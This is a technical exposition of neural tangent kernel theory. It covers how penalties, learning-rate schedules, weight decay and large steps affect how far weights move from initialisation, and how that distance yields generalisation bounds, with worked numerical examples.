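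Plenk and colleagues' proof uses a lower bound on the second derivative of the penalised loss. The penalty contributes $\beta$ in every direction, and the curvature of a convex loss can only add to it. The curvature of the network can subtract from it, but by an amount that vanishes as the width grows. In a wide enough network the total is at least $\beta/2$, so the gradient decays at least as fast as $e^{-\beta t/2}$ and the weights converge. The proof covers cross-entropy with hard labels.

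The loss has to be convex in the outputs. The squared error of predicted probabilities isn't, and Plenk and colleagues give an example with one data point, a target probability of one half and $\beta=0.01$. The best output without the penalty is 0. If training starts from an output of 5.5, the penalised objective has a minimum at 5.24, so training would stop almost where it began. The penalty must also pull the weights towards their starting values, since decay towards zero has a different effect.

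Label smoothing gives every class a positive probability, for example by replacing a hard label with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. For two classes, the loss is then smallest at a finite output with the same sign as the label and magnitude $\log(0.95/0.05)\approx2.9$. If the initial outputs are zero, the linearised model converges to the nearest weights that produce these outputs, at a distance of $2.9\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ from the initial weights. This distance is 2.9 times the limit under the squared loss, and like that limit it depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix.

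The guarantee for smoothed labels is much weaker in practice. The required width grows as $\mu$ shrinks, where $\mu$ measures how steep the loss must be when it is still above its minimum. The proof's lower bound on $\mu$ is exponentially small in the number of training points $n$, of order $2^{-20n}$ with the probabilities above and zero starting output.

For more than two classes, adding the same number to every class score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Without the penalty, the result for standard cross-entropy therefore covers only the scores after subtracting their average, which still determine the probabilities. The kernel here is that of the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. In a small three-class experiment, this kernel stayed constant while the kernel of the probabilities changed.

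Plenk and colleagues compared the options by training a four-layer network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones and tracking the kernel at three inputs. With hard labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged within the run, so the enormous times in the one-point example don't predict how long divergence takes on real data. With label smoothing, the kernel settled at a value clearly different from its initial one. With a penalty of $\beta=0.01$, it hardly changed, even at a fairly small width.

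## What do the learning-rate schedule and weight decay change?

With small steps, the learning-rate schedule affects the distance from initialisation almost entirely through the effective training time $S_T$, the sum of the learning rates. If the rates fall so fast that this sum stays finite, the weights stay within a fixed distance of initialisation, but the network may never fit the labels. Large steps can shrink the weight norms where gradient flow would make them grow. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, eventually takes a wide network out of the kernel regime.

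### A distance bound for any schedule

With small enough learning rates the loss falls at every step, and the terms $\eta_t\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|^2$ add up to at most $2\mathcal L_0$, twice the starting loss, as in the earlier argument about layer balance. The distance from initialisation is at most the total length of the steps, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\le\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|\le\sqrt{\sum_{t<T}\eta_t}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t<T}\eta_t\|\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_t)\|^2}\le\sqrt{2\,S_T\,\mathcal L_0}.$$

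This holds for a network of any width. Under the squared loss with labels of $\pm1$ and zero starting output, $\mathcal L_0=\frac12$ and the bound is $\sqrt{S_T}$. The table gives its value for four schedules that start at a rate of 0.1. The geometric schedule lowers the rate by 1 per cent at every step.

| Schedule | Growth of the bound | $T=100$ | $T=10^4$ | $T=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $T^{1/2}$ | 3.2 | 32 | 316 |
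| $1/\sqrt t$ | $T^{1/4}$ | 1.4 | 4.5 | 14 |
| $1/t$ | $\sqrt{\log T}$ | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Geometric | bounded | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The bound is far too loose for long runs at a constant learning rate. In the kernel regime, the distance levels off at $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$ under the squared loss and grows only like $\log(S_T)/\gamma$ under the logistic loss. With a $1/t$ schedule, the distance under the logistic loss would grow no faster than $\log\log T$, but the guaranteed loss would fall only about as fast as $1/\log T$.

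The bound depends on the loss falling at every step. Nguwi and Privault (2026), in *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function*, don't assume this, because they study stochastic gradient descent on fresh samples. They bound each layer's gradient by the norm of the other layer, so without weight decay the sum of the two norms can grow by a factor of $1+\eta_t$ per step. Over a run, it can grow by a factor of up to $e^{S_T}$, where $S_T$ is the sum of the learning rates. This factor is about 22,000 at $S_T=10$. Their bound also stays finite when the rates have a finite sum, and one can compute it before training, but at a constant rate it soon grows too large to be useful.

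### Which labels does a schedule leave unfitted?

In the kernel regime we can replace the inequality with an exact formula. Let $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ be the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of the kernel matrix $K$. In the linearised model, step $t$ multiplies the error along $v_i$ by $1-\eta_t\lambda_i/n$. Starting from zero output, the fraction of the label component $v_i^\top y$ that training has fitted after $T$ steps is therefore

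$$\phi_i=1-\prod_{t<T}\left(1-\frac{\eta_t\lambda_i}{n}\right).$$

Moving the weights a distance $r$ in the direction that changes the output along $v_i$ changes it by $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,r$. These directions are orthogonal for different $i$, so the squared distances add up:

$$\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2=\sum_i\frac{(v_i^\top y)^2\,\phi_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The order of the rates doesn't affect the product, so in the linearised model a schedule and its reverse end at the same weights. For small rates the fraction is close to $1-e^{-\lambda_iS_T/n}$, which depends on the schedule only through $S_T$.

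Training soon fits a direction with a large eigenvalue, which then adds $(v_i^\top y)^2/\lambda_i$ to the squared distance. When the eigenvalue is small, $\phi_i$ is about $\lambda_iS_T/n$, and the direction adds about $(v_i^\top y)^2\lambda_iS_T^2/n^2$, which vanishes with the eigenvalue. When training time is limited, directions with $\lambda_i$ near $1.26\,n/S_T$ add the most for a given $(v_i^\top y)^2$. If labels of $\pm1$ lay entirely along such directions, the distance would be $0.64\sqrt{S_T}$, so the general bound has the right order in the worst case.

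For the two nearly identical inputs from earlier, with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, training that stops at $S_T=10$ fits a shared label almost completely, at a squared distance of 1.05. It fits opposite labels only 39 per cent, at a squared distance of 3.1, whereas a full fit needs 20.

The geometric schedule in the table never gets beyond this point, because its rates add up to 10. With the $1/t$ schedule, the unfitted part shrinks like $T^{-0.1\lambda_i/n}$, which tends to zero, but after a million steps 93 per cent of the opposite labels would remain unfitted. Fast decay and early stopping thus both keep the weights in a smaller ball by leaving unfitted the labels that need the largest weight change to fit.

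### Early stopping and noisy labels

Like early stopping, a penalty of $\frac\beta2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ leaves mostly unfitted the parts of the labels that would need a large weight change to fit. In the linearised model, it fits a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+n\beta)$ of the label component along the $i$-th kernel eigenvector, as in kernel ridge regression. With $\beta=1/S_T$ and $u=\lambda_iS_T/n$, this fraction is $u/(1+u)$, compared with $1-e^{-u}$ for early stopping. At $u=0.1$ both fractions are a little over 9 per cent, and at $u=1$ the penalty fits 50 per cent and early stopping fits 63 per cent.

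*Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) proves that stopping according to the sum of the step sizes gives almost the same error bounds as ridge regression. Hu and colleagues found that networks trained with ridge-type regularisers performed similarly to networks trained with early stopping.

For stochastic gradient descent, $S_T$ alone no longer describes a schedule. According to *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025), smaller learning rates add less noise but also shorten the training time available for learning and for removing noise from early steps. A schedule that decays too early can therefore leave noise in the model as well as labels unfitted.

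Random labels are expensive to fit, so stopping early seems an obvious precaution when some labels are wrong. In support of this, Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, proved a bound for one-hidden-layer networks with smooth activations, trained at a constant rate. The expected gap between test and training loss is at most a constant times

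$$\frac{S_T}{n}\left(1+\frac{S_T}{n}\right)\mathbb E\left[\min_{\theta}\left(\mathcal L(\theta)+O\!\left(\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{S_T}\right)\right)\right],$$

where the minimum is small if some network close to initialisation fits the data. The width must be at least of order $S_T^5$. If the network can represent the true function at a fixed distance from initialisation, and $S_T$ grows like $n^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ below 1, the test loss converges to the level of the label noise.

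Richards and Kuzborskij also explain why a $1/t$ learning-rate schedule doesn't give a useful guarantee on test loss. An earlier stability argument shows that the generalisation gap vanishes under this schedule as $n$ grows, but the training loss is only guaranteed to stay below a constant, and a network that has learned nothing can meet both conditions.

But early stopping isn't always the best response to noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 photographs of cars with random labels. In small or shallow networks, the test error on cats and dogs eventually rose as the network fitted the cars. In large, deep convolutional networks it hardly rose, and it was lowest after the network had fitted the random label of every car.

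They then found a kernel model in which this provably happens. Its inputs lie on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are random, and the rest follow a linear rule. If $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the kernel matrix behaves like a linear kernel plus a multiple $b$ of the identity, after rescaling. The identity part helps fit individual training points without affecting predictions elsewhere, so it acts like a ridge penalty built into the kernel.

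The formulas of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová imply that the best strength is

$$b^*=\frac{1-a^2}{a^2},\qquad a=(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi},$$

which is about 1.45 when a fifth of the labels are random. If $b$ is smaller, the kernel has too little built-in regularisation, and early stopping supplies the rest. If $b$ is larger, training should run to the end, though another kernel would do better. At $b=b^*$, fitting every label exactly gives a lower test error than any stopping time or any other kernel in the family. The model doesn't explain how a deep network would arrive at such a kernel, which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open.

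### Learning rates with a built-in limit

One can also choose the schedule specifically to limit the weights. Sung, Kratsios and Forman (2025), in *Guiding Two-Layer Neural Network Lipschitzness via Gradient Descent Learning Rate Constraints*, do this for a network with hidden weights $W$ and output weights $B$. Their target is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For the hidden weights, the learning rate must satisfy

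$$\eta_t\le\frac{C\,g(t)}{L_\sigma\|B\|\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(\|B\|\,\|\sigma(Wx_i+b)\|+|c|+|y_i|\bigr)\|x_i\|},$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the biases, $L_\sigma$ bounds the slope of the activation, $C$ is a free constant, and $g$ is a decay function that the user picks. Similar caps apply to the other weights.

The denominator is $n/2$ times an upper bound on the length of the gradient. Multiplying the rate by the gradient therefore gives a step of length at most $2Cg(t)/n$, whatever the data and the loss. The caps limit the movement by construction, and adding up the steps limits the total to about $2C\,G(T)/n$, where $G(T)$ is the accumulated value of $g$. Since the Lipschitz constant is at most $L_\sigma\|B\|\|W\|$, it satisfies, with high probability and up to constants,

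$$\text{Lipschitz constant}\;\lesssim\;L_\sigma\left(\sqrt{\max(m,d)}+\frac{C\,G(T)}{n}\right)^2 .$$

The network appears to get smoother with more data only because the caps shrink the learning rate in proportion to $1/n$. With $C=1$, $G(T)=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the hidden weights can move by only about 0.02 over the whole run. To allow the same movement at every sample size, $C$ would have to grow in proportion to $n$, and the apparent benefit of more data would disappear.

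Sung and colleagues derive a guarantee that the gap between test and training loss is at most this Lipschitz bound times a term of order $n^{-1/d}$. The Lipschitz bound grows linearly with the width $m$, as they acknowledge in the heading of their corollary, though in places they describe the guarantee as independent of the width. Only the $n^{-1/d}$ term is independent of it. For $m=200$ and $d=10$, ignoring constants, the product falls below 1 only when $n$ reaches about $10^{23}$ examples.

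The factor of $m$ comes from the starting weights, not from training. The proof bounds each layer's norm instead of its distance from initialisation, so the bound is large even for an untrained network.

Sung and colleagues trained networks of width 200 or 250 on simple functions of one variable for 100 steps. A constant learning rate gave about the same training speed and test error as a decaying one. The decaying rate gave a smaller and less variable Lipschitz constant in some runs, but their conclusion describes the two as similar in regularity. Such short runs on one-dimensional inputs provide little evidence about whether the caps would help elsewhere.

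### Steps too large for gradient flow

So far the schedule has mattered mainly through $S_T$. That changes when the steps are large enough for the squared gradient norm to matter in the one-step identity. In the two-layer linear example with one data point, width $m=10{,}000$ and a starting kernel of 2, each step at a constant rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error by $1-2\eta$, to leading order in the width. If $u$ is the remaining error $1-f$ before a step, each layer's squared norm changes by

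$$2\eta\,u(1-u)+\eta^2u^2 .$$

Since $u$ takes the values $1,\ (1-2\eta),\ (1-2\eta)^2,\dots$, this is a sum of geometric series. For rates below 1, the two layers together gain

$$1-\frac{\eta}{2(1-\eta)}$$

in squared norm over the whole run.

| Learning rate | Gain in squared norm, both layers | Squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
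| 2/3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

At a learning rate of 0.5, a single step fits the label. At higher rates, the output overshoots the label and oscillates around it, and each overshoot lowers the norm more than the squared-gradient term raises it. The network still ends almost the same distance from its starting weights, because the extra decrease in norm comes from a tiny movement along the long vector of starting weights. The norm can therefore rise or fall depending on the learning rate while the network stays in the kernel regime.

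The formula breaks down at a learning rate $\eta$ of 1, because the error no longer shrinks. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* describes a "catapult effect" at rates between 2 and 4 divided by the starting curvature of the loss, which here means between 1 and 2. The error first grows so large that terms normally negligible in a wide network start to reduce the kernel. Training converges once the curvature has fallen below $2/\eta$.

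The example's kernel is the total squared norm of both layers divided by $m$, so a catapult greatly reduces the norm. At a learning rate of 1.5, the error doubles with each step and reaches order $\sqrt m=100$ after about seven steps. For training to converge, the kernel must fall from 2 to below 1.33, so the total squared norm must fall from 20,000 to below 13,333. This requires the weights to move a distance of at least 26, compared with 0.7 for small rates, which takes training out of the kernel regime.

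Experiments with deep networks under the squared loss showed the same three phases, though ReLU networks could train at learning rates up to about 12 divided by the starting curvature, rather than 4 divided by it. Test accuracy was often highest in the catapult phase, which kernel theory does not cover.

Ordinary networks often reach this kind of instability later in training. Their sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, in a regime called the edge of stability. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 photographs from two classes. With larger learning rates, the leading eigenvectors of the final kernel matrix aligned better with the labels. Most of the improvement came while the sharpness was falling. In one such period, a standard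 measure of alignment rose by 0.0048 per step. Over the next 15 steps, as the sharpness rose again, the alignment fell by 0.0014 per step.

Better alignment lowers $y^\top K^{-1}y$ after normalisation, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may help explain why large learning rates often lead to lower test error. This is plausible, but the bound they rely on, from Arora and colleagues, uses the kernel at initialisation and requires it to stay nearly constant, so a small $y^\top K^{-1}y$ for the final kernel doesn't mean that the weights moved a short distance.

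A separate line of work derives a limit on the function directly from stability. If gradient descent at rate $\eta$ settles where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$, the function can't be too irregular. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, proved this for inputs with one dimension. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, use a version for any dimension:

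$$\sum_k|v_k|\,\|w_k\|\,g_k\;\le\;\frac1\eta-\frac12+(R+1)\sqrt{2\mathcal L(\theta)} .$$

The sum runs over the hidden neurons, where neuron $k$ has incoming weights $w_k$ and outgoing weight $v_k$. $R$ is the largest input length, and the factor $g_k$ is small for neurons that are active on only a few training points. Once the training loss is zero, the limit is 9.5 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 1.5 at a learning rate of 0.5. A larger learning rate thus gives a smaller function class, whereas in the kernel regime a larger $S_T$ gives a larger one.

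This limit is weak because the factors $g_k$ can be negligible. If all inputs lie on a sphere, a neuron with a bias can respond to only one training point, which makes its $g_k$ negligible. Liang and colleagues prove that a network of width at most $n$ can then fit any labels of $\pm1$ with a sharpness of at most $1+3/n$, so stability at any learning rate below about 2 does not rule out any labelling. Many kernel-regime theorems assume inputs on a sphere, though often with networks that have no biases. Liang and colleagues note that a guarantee of order $n^{-1/4}$ still holds for such networks when the inputs are uniformly distributed.

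### Weight decay

Weight decay adds $\frac\omega2\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Under gradient flow, the growth formula for layer $l$ of a homogeneous network gains one term:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_l\|_F^2=-\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'(f_i)\,f_i-2\omega\|W_l\|_F^2 .$$

The new term is proportional to the layer's squared norm, so it usually dominates in a wide network. A hidden layer of width 1,000 has a squared norm of about a million. With $\omega=10^{-4}$, decay removes 200 from this per unit of training time, while fitting labels of $\pm1$ under the squared loss adds at most 0.5. The gap between the squared norms of two layers, which is constant without decay, shrinks as $e^{-2\omega t}$.

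Weight decay also bounds the norm. Gradient flow never raises the penalised loss, so the weights stay in a ball centred on zero with squared radius $\|\theta_0\|^2+2\mathcal L_0/\omega$. *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin, 2026) uses a radius of this form in its convergence theorem for gradient descent. The radius grows with the width because it includes $\|\theta_0\|$.

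The distance from initialisation stops being useful almost immediately. Decay alone moves a hidden layer by about $\omega t\,m$, which reaches 1 at $t=10$ for the layer described above. The kernel stays useful much longer, because shrinking all the weights by a common factor changes only the scale of the network's features. In a homogeneous network with $L$ layers, multiplying all the weights by $e^{-\omega t}$ multiplies every gradient by $e^{-(L-1)\omega t}$ and the kernel by $e^{-2(L-1)\omega t}$.

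Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization*, showed that in the limit of infinite width nothing else happens to the kernel during training:

$$k_t(x,x')=e^{-2(L-1)\omega t}\,k_0(x,x').$$

The proof relies on a conjecture about wide networks that Gur-Ari and Aitken proved for polynomial activations. With finite steps, the sum of the learning rates, $S_T$, replaces the training time $t$, so the kernel stays nearly constant as long as $(L-1)\,\omega S_T$ is much smaller than 1. For three layers, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay $\omega=5\times10^{-4}$, the kernel halves after about 3,500 steps. A schedule whose learning rates have a finite sum can keep a network in the kernel regime despite weight decay, provided that $\omega$ times the sum is small.

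During that time, weight decay acts like ridge regression. With a fixed kernel under the squared loss, the output along $v_i$ settles at a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+nL\omega}$$

of the label component. This is the formula for a penalty on the distance from initialisation with $\beta=L\omega$, but such a penalty leaves the kernel alone. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) treats the penalty centred on the initial weights as the natural regulariser of the kernel regime, and points out that the arguments for it no longer hold once networks learn features.

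At infinite width under the squared loss, the kernel and then the output decay to zero, so a network that has fitted its labels no longer fits them after a time of order $1/\omega$. In Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's experiments with finite networks, the output didn't decay to zero, but test accuracy peaked after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\omega)$, over six orders of magnitude of $\eta\omega$.

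### What happens after the kernel has shrunk

The two-layer linear example shows what stops the decay at finite width. Among all weights that give an output $f\ge0$, the smallest total squared norm is $2\sqrt m\,f$, reached when the two layers are equal. The penalised loss is then

$$\tfrac12(1-f)^2+\omega\sqrt m\,f ,$$

and its minimum is at $f=1-\omega\sqrt m$ if $\omega$ is below $1/\sqrt m$, and at zero otherwise. For $m=10{,}000$ the threshold is 0.01. The table compares the end of training without decay and with $\omega=0.001$.

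| | No decay | $\omega=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.9 |
| Squared norm, each layer | 10,000.5 | 90 |
| Kernel | 2.0001 | 0.018 |
| Distance moved, each layer | 0.5 | 94 |

With decay, the network first fits the label almost exactly, as it would in the kernel regime. Over a training time of a few thousand, the weights then shrink and the fit gets slightly worse, until the remaining error grows the weights as fast as decay shrinks them. For a fixed $\omega$, a wide enough network is on the side of the threshold where training ends at zero. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same result for infinitely wide homogeneous networks in the scaling used here. Under a scaling that lets networks learn features, training with decay ends at a useful function instead.

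Weight decay leaves a fraction $nL\omega/(\lambda_i+nL\omega)$ of each label component unfitted, so the largest fractions remain along the smallest eigenvalues. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) show that, under some simplifying assumptions, this remaining error strengthens the kernel along directions that matter for the task, while decay weakens it everywhere else. Grokking means that a network fits its training data long before its test error improves.

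Pracher and colleagues predict a delay of order $1/(\eta\omega)$ steps, and found that scaling when they trained networks on modular addition at thousands of combinations of $\eta$ and $\omega$. The scaling alone doesn't prove that feature learning caused the improvement, because linear models with weight decay can show the same delay, as the researchers acknowledge. But they also observed that the kernel kept changing to reflect the structure of the task after the network had fitted the training data, which can't happen in a linear model. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) had already speculated that weight decay speeds up grokking by moving networks out of the kernel regime. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) studies large starting weights with very weak decay, the combination that makes the contrast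 strongest.

Adding noise can keep the kernel from shrinking. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2020) adds Gaussian noise at every step, exactly enough to replace the variance that weight decay removes. Without any data, each weight would wander far from its starting value, but the weights as a whole would still look like standard Gaussian draws. The kernel of a wide network is an average over its neurons, so it depends on their distribution and not on where each one started.

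Chen and colleagues proved that when an infinitely wide network with smooth activations and a large enough output scale is trained on data, the distribution of its neurons stays close to the initial one and the training loss falls exponentially to a low level. The network therefore remains in the kernel regime even though its weights end up far from initialisation, so the function class has to limit how much the distribution changes instead of how far the weights move.

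## How does a limit on weight movement become a guarantee on test error?

If training moves the weights of a wide network by at most $B$, and the kernel matrix $K$ has ones on its diagonal, then the test error exceeds the training error by at most about $2B/\sqrt n$, plus smaller terms. The width doesn't appear in the main term. Under the squared loss, $B$ is about $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, so one can compute the main term from the data before training.

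### The complexity of a ball around initialisation

Take the linearised model and let its weights range over every $\theta_0+\Delta$ with $\|\Delta\|\le B$. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the output on $x_i$ at initialisation, so that the output there is $f(x_i;\theta_0)+\langle g_i,\Delta\rangle$. In the Rademacher complexity, coin flips $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ multiply these outputs. The starting outputs don't depend on $\Delta$, so their contribution averages to zero. The best $\Delta$ has length $B$ and points along $\sum_i\varepsilon_ig_i$, which gives

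$$\mathcal R_n=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_{\|\Delta\|\le B}\Big\langle\sum_i\varepsilon_ig_i,\Delta\Big\rangle=\frac Bn\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\Big\|\sum_i\varepsilon_ig_i\Big\| .$$

An average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. In the squared length, the cross terms contain $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ and average to zero, so only the terms $\|g_i\|^2=k(x_i,x_i)$ remain:

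$$\mathcal R_n\le\frac Bn\sqrt{\sum_ik(x_i,x_i)}=\frac{B\sqrt{\operatorname{trace}K}}{n}.$$

If $K$ has ones on its diagonal, its trace is $n$ and the complexity is at most $B/\sqrt n$. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ comes from cancellation, since $n$ unit vectors with random signs add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt n$ rather than $n$. The proof uses only one inequality, and the Khintchine–Kahane inequality shows that this step loses a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, so the complexity is at least $B/\sqrt{2n}$.

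### The same ball as a set of functions

The kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) consists of the functions $x\mapsto\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0),\Delta\rangle$. The norm of such a function is the length of the shortest weight change $\Delta$ that produces it. If the network starts from zero output, the functions that the linearised network can represent with weights within distance $B$ of initialisation are exactly those with RKHS norm at most $B$.

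This norm limits how fast a function can change between inputs that are similar under the kernel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a function $h$ with norm at most $B$ satisfies

$$|h(x)-h(x')|\le B\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,x')+k(x',x')} .$$

For the two nearly identical inputs from earlier, with kernel values of 1 and 0.9, the square root is $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. Opposite labels differ by 2, so $B$ must be at least 4.47 and $B^2$ at least 20, the same value as before.

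Some useful functions have a small norm. Arora and colleagues expand the kernel of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network, for inputs of unit length, as

$$k(x,x')=\frac{x\cdot x'}4+\frac{(x\cdot x')\arcsin(x\cdot x')}{2\pi}.$$

The first term is a quarter of the ordinary linear kernel, so any function $\beta\cdot x$ with $\|\beta\|=1$ has a norm of at most 2, however many data points there are. The diagonal of the full kernel is $\tfrac12$, so with $n=10{,}000$ the ball of radius 2 has a complexity of at most $2/\sqrt{20{,}000}\approx0.014$.

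### Adding the linearisation error

A real network isn't linear in its weights. Suppose that for all weights in the ball, its outputs on the training inputs differ from the linearised model's by at most $e$. Multiplying these differences by random signs (±1) and averaging them gives at most $e$, so the network's complexity exceeds the linearised model's by at most $e$. This holds even if the two differ more on other inputs, because the complexity depends only on the training inputs.

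For smooth activations, the linearisation error $e$ is at most $\tfrac12B^2$ times the largest second derivative of the output with respect to the weights. Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization* that Liu and colleagues bounded this derivative near initialisation by a constant times $1/\sqrt m$. The constant grew exponentially with depth, but Banerjee and colleagues later avoided this growth by choosing a suitable variance for the starting weights. The error is then of order $B^2/\sqrt m$.

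For deep ReLU networks, Li and colleagues prove a bound of order $L^{8/3}B^{4/3}/m^{1/6}$, up to logarithms. With $B^2=10$ and a target of $e=0.01$, the smooth network needs a width of 250,000 and the ReLU network a width of $10^{16}$, ignoring constants, logarithms and depth.

Arora and colleagues get a better rate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by also restricting the class to networks in which no neuron's weight vector moves by more than $R$. As before, only a fraction of about $0.8R$ of the neurons can then switch on or off at a given input, and each contributes an error of at most $2R/\sqrt m$. The total error is at most about $1.6R^2\sqrt m$, plus a smaller term for random variation in the number of such neurons.

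If the movement is spread evenly over the neurons, $R$ is $B/\sqrt m$ and the error is $1.6B^2/\sqrt m$, which has the same form as for smooth activations. A width of 2.6 million is then enough in the example. But the proven bound on each neuron's movement, $R=2n/(\lambda_0\sqrt m)$, is much larger because it uses a worst-case estimate of how unevenly the neurons move. With $n=10{,}000$ and $\lambda_0=0.1$, it requires a width of about $4\times10^{25}$.

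### Why the radius needs a grid

The theorem that links complexity to test error applies to a function class chosen before the data are seen. The centre of the ball, which is the starting weights, meets this condition if the weights are random, but not if the network was pretrained on the same examples. The radius doesn't meet it, because how far training moves the weights depends on the labels.

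For any one radius, the theorem fails on a small fraction of possible data sets. Different radii can fail on different data sets, so a radius chosen after seeing the data might be one that fails on it. To avoid this, one can list the radii $1,2,3,\dots$ in advance and allow radius $j$ a failure probability of $\delta/(j(j+1))$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds for all the radii at once, and one can use the smallest radius that covers the distance the weights actually moved.

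Arora and colleagues use the same integer radii, but they stop the list at order $\sqrt{n/\lambda_0}$, since the weights can't move farther than that, and take a union bound over this finite list. The infinite list needs no such limit. Either method loosens the bound only slightly, by rounding the distance up and increasing a logarithm.

### The full bound

Let $\hat B$ be the distance from initialisation, rounded up to the next whole number. Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and $c$ and that its slope with respect to the output is at most $\rho$. In other words, it is bounded and Lipschitz. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample,

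$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\text{training loss}+\frac{2\rho\,\hat B\sqrt{\operatorname{trace}K}}{n}+2\rho\,e+3c\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(2\hat B(\hat B+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}} ,$$

where $e$ is the linearisation error for the ball of radius $\hat B$. The bound on $e$ has its own small probability of failure, over the random starting weights.

The theorem does not directly cover the squared loss or the logistic loss, because both are unbounded. But the guarantee can use a different loss from the one used in training. Arora and colleagues use the ramp loss, which is 1 if $y_if_i\le0$, 0 if $y_if_i\ge1$, and $1-y_if_i$ in between. Its slope is at most 1 in magnitude, and it is never smaller than the classification error, so a bound on the ramp loss also bounds the error rate.

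The table gives the terms' values for $n=10{,}000$, a kernel matrix with unit diagonal, $B^2=10$ and $\delta=0.01$. They are for a network that fits labels of $\pm1$ exactly and is wide enough for $e=0.01$.

| Term | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Ramp loss on the sample | 0 |
| Complexity | Ball of radius 4 | 0.08 |
| Linearisation | Finite width | 0.02 |
| Confidence | Chance of an unlucky sample, and the choice of radius | 0.06 |

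The total is 0.16, so with high probability the network misclassifies at most 16 per cent of new examples. Rounding $B$ up from 3.16 to 4 adds 0.017 to the total.

The bound covers every function in the ball, so it holds whenever training stops. With $S_T=100$ and labels of $\pm1$, the schedule bound $\sqrt{S_T}$ limits the distance to 10, however the labels are assigned, and the complexity and confidence terms add up to 0.27. If the labels are random coin flips, no classifier can have a test error below 0.5, so the ramp loss on the training set must be at least 0.23, minus the linearisation term. In a wide network, weights that have moved so little therefore cannot have fitted random labels.

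### Why bounds on the whole norm grow with width

Older bounds limit the size of the weights instead of how far they move. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the gap between training and test error by a multiple of

$$\frac{2^L\,\|x\|}{\sqrt n}\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F ,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the largest input length. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, reduced the factor $2^L$ to $\sqrt L$, and could remove it altogether if they accepted a slower decay in $n$. Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, took up the remaining $\sqrt L$.

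The literature calls these formulas size-independent because none of them contains the width explicitly, but in the kernel regime the norms themselves depend on the width. The division by $\sqrt m$ counts as part of the weights, so a hidden layer's initial norm of about $m$ becomes about $\sqrt m$. The input layer also contributes $\sqrt m$ and the output layer contributes 1, so the product before training is near $m^{(L-1)/2}$. For four layers of width 1,000, this is about 32,000.

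In the one-hidden-layer network with inputs of unit length, the whole-norm bound is of order $\sqrt{md/n}$. Since $md$ is the number of trained weights, this is no better than classical bounds that count weights.

A sharper proof couldn't fix this, because a ball around zero that contains the starting weights also contains some very large functions. Suppose half the neurons have output sign $+1$ and half have $-1$. Give the first half the weight vector $\sqrt d\,u$ and the second half $-\sqrt d\,u$, for some unit vector $u$. The squared norm is $md$, the same as for typical random weights, but the network now computes

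$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{md}}2\;u\cdot x .$$

The contributions of random weights mostly cancel, while those of the second network's weights all add up. Both networks have the same norm, so a limit on the norm can't exclude the second one, but a limit on the distance from initialisation easily does.

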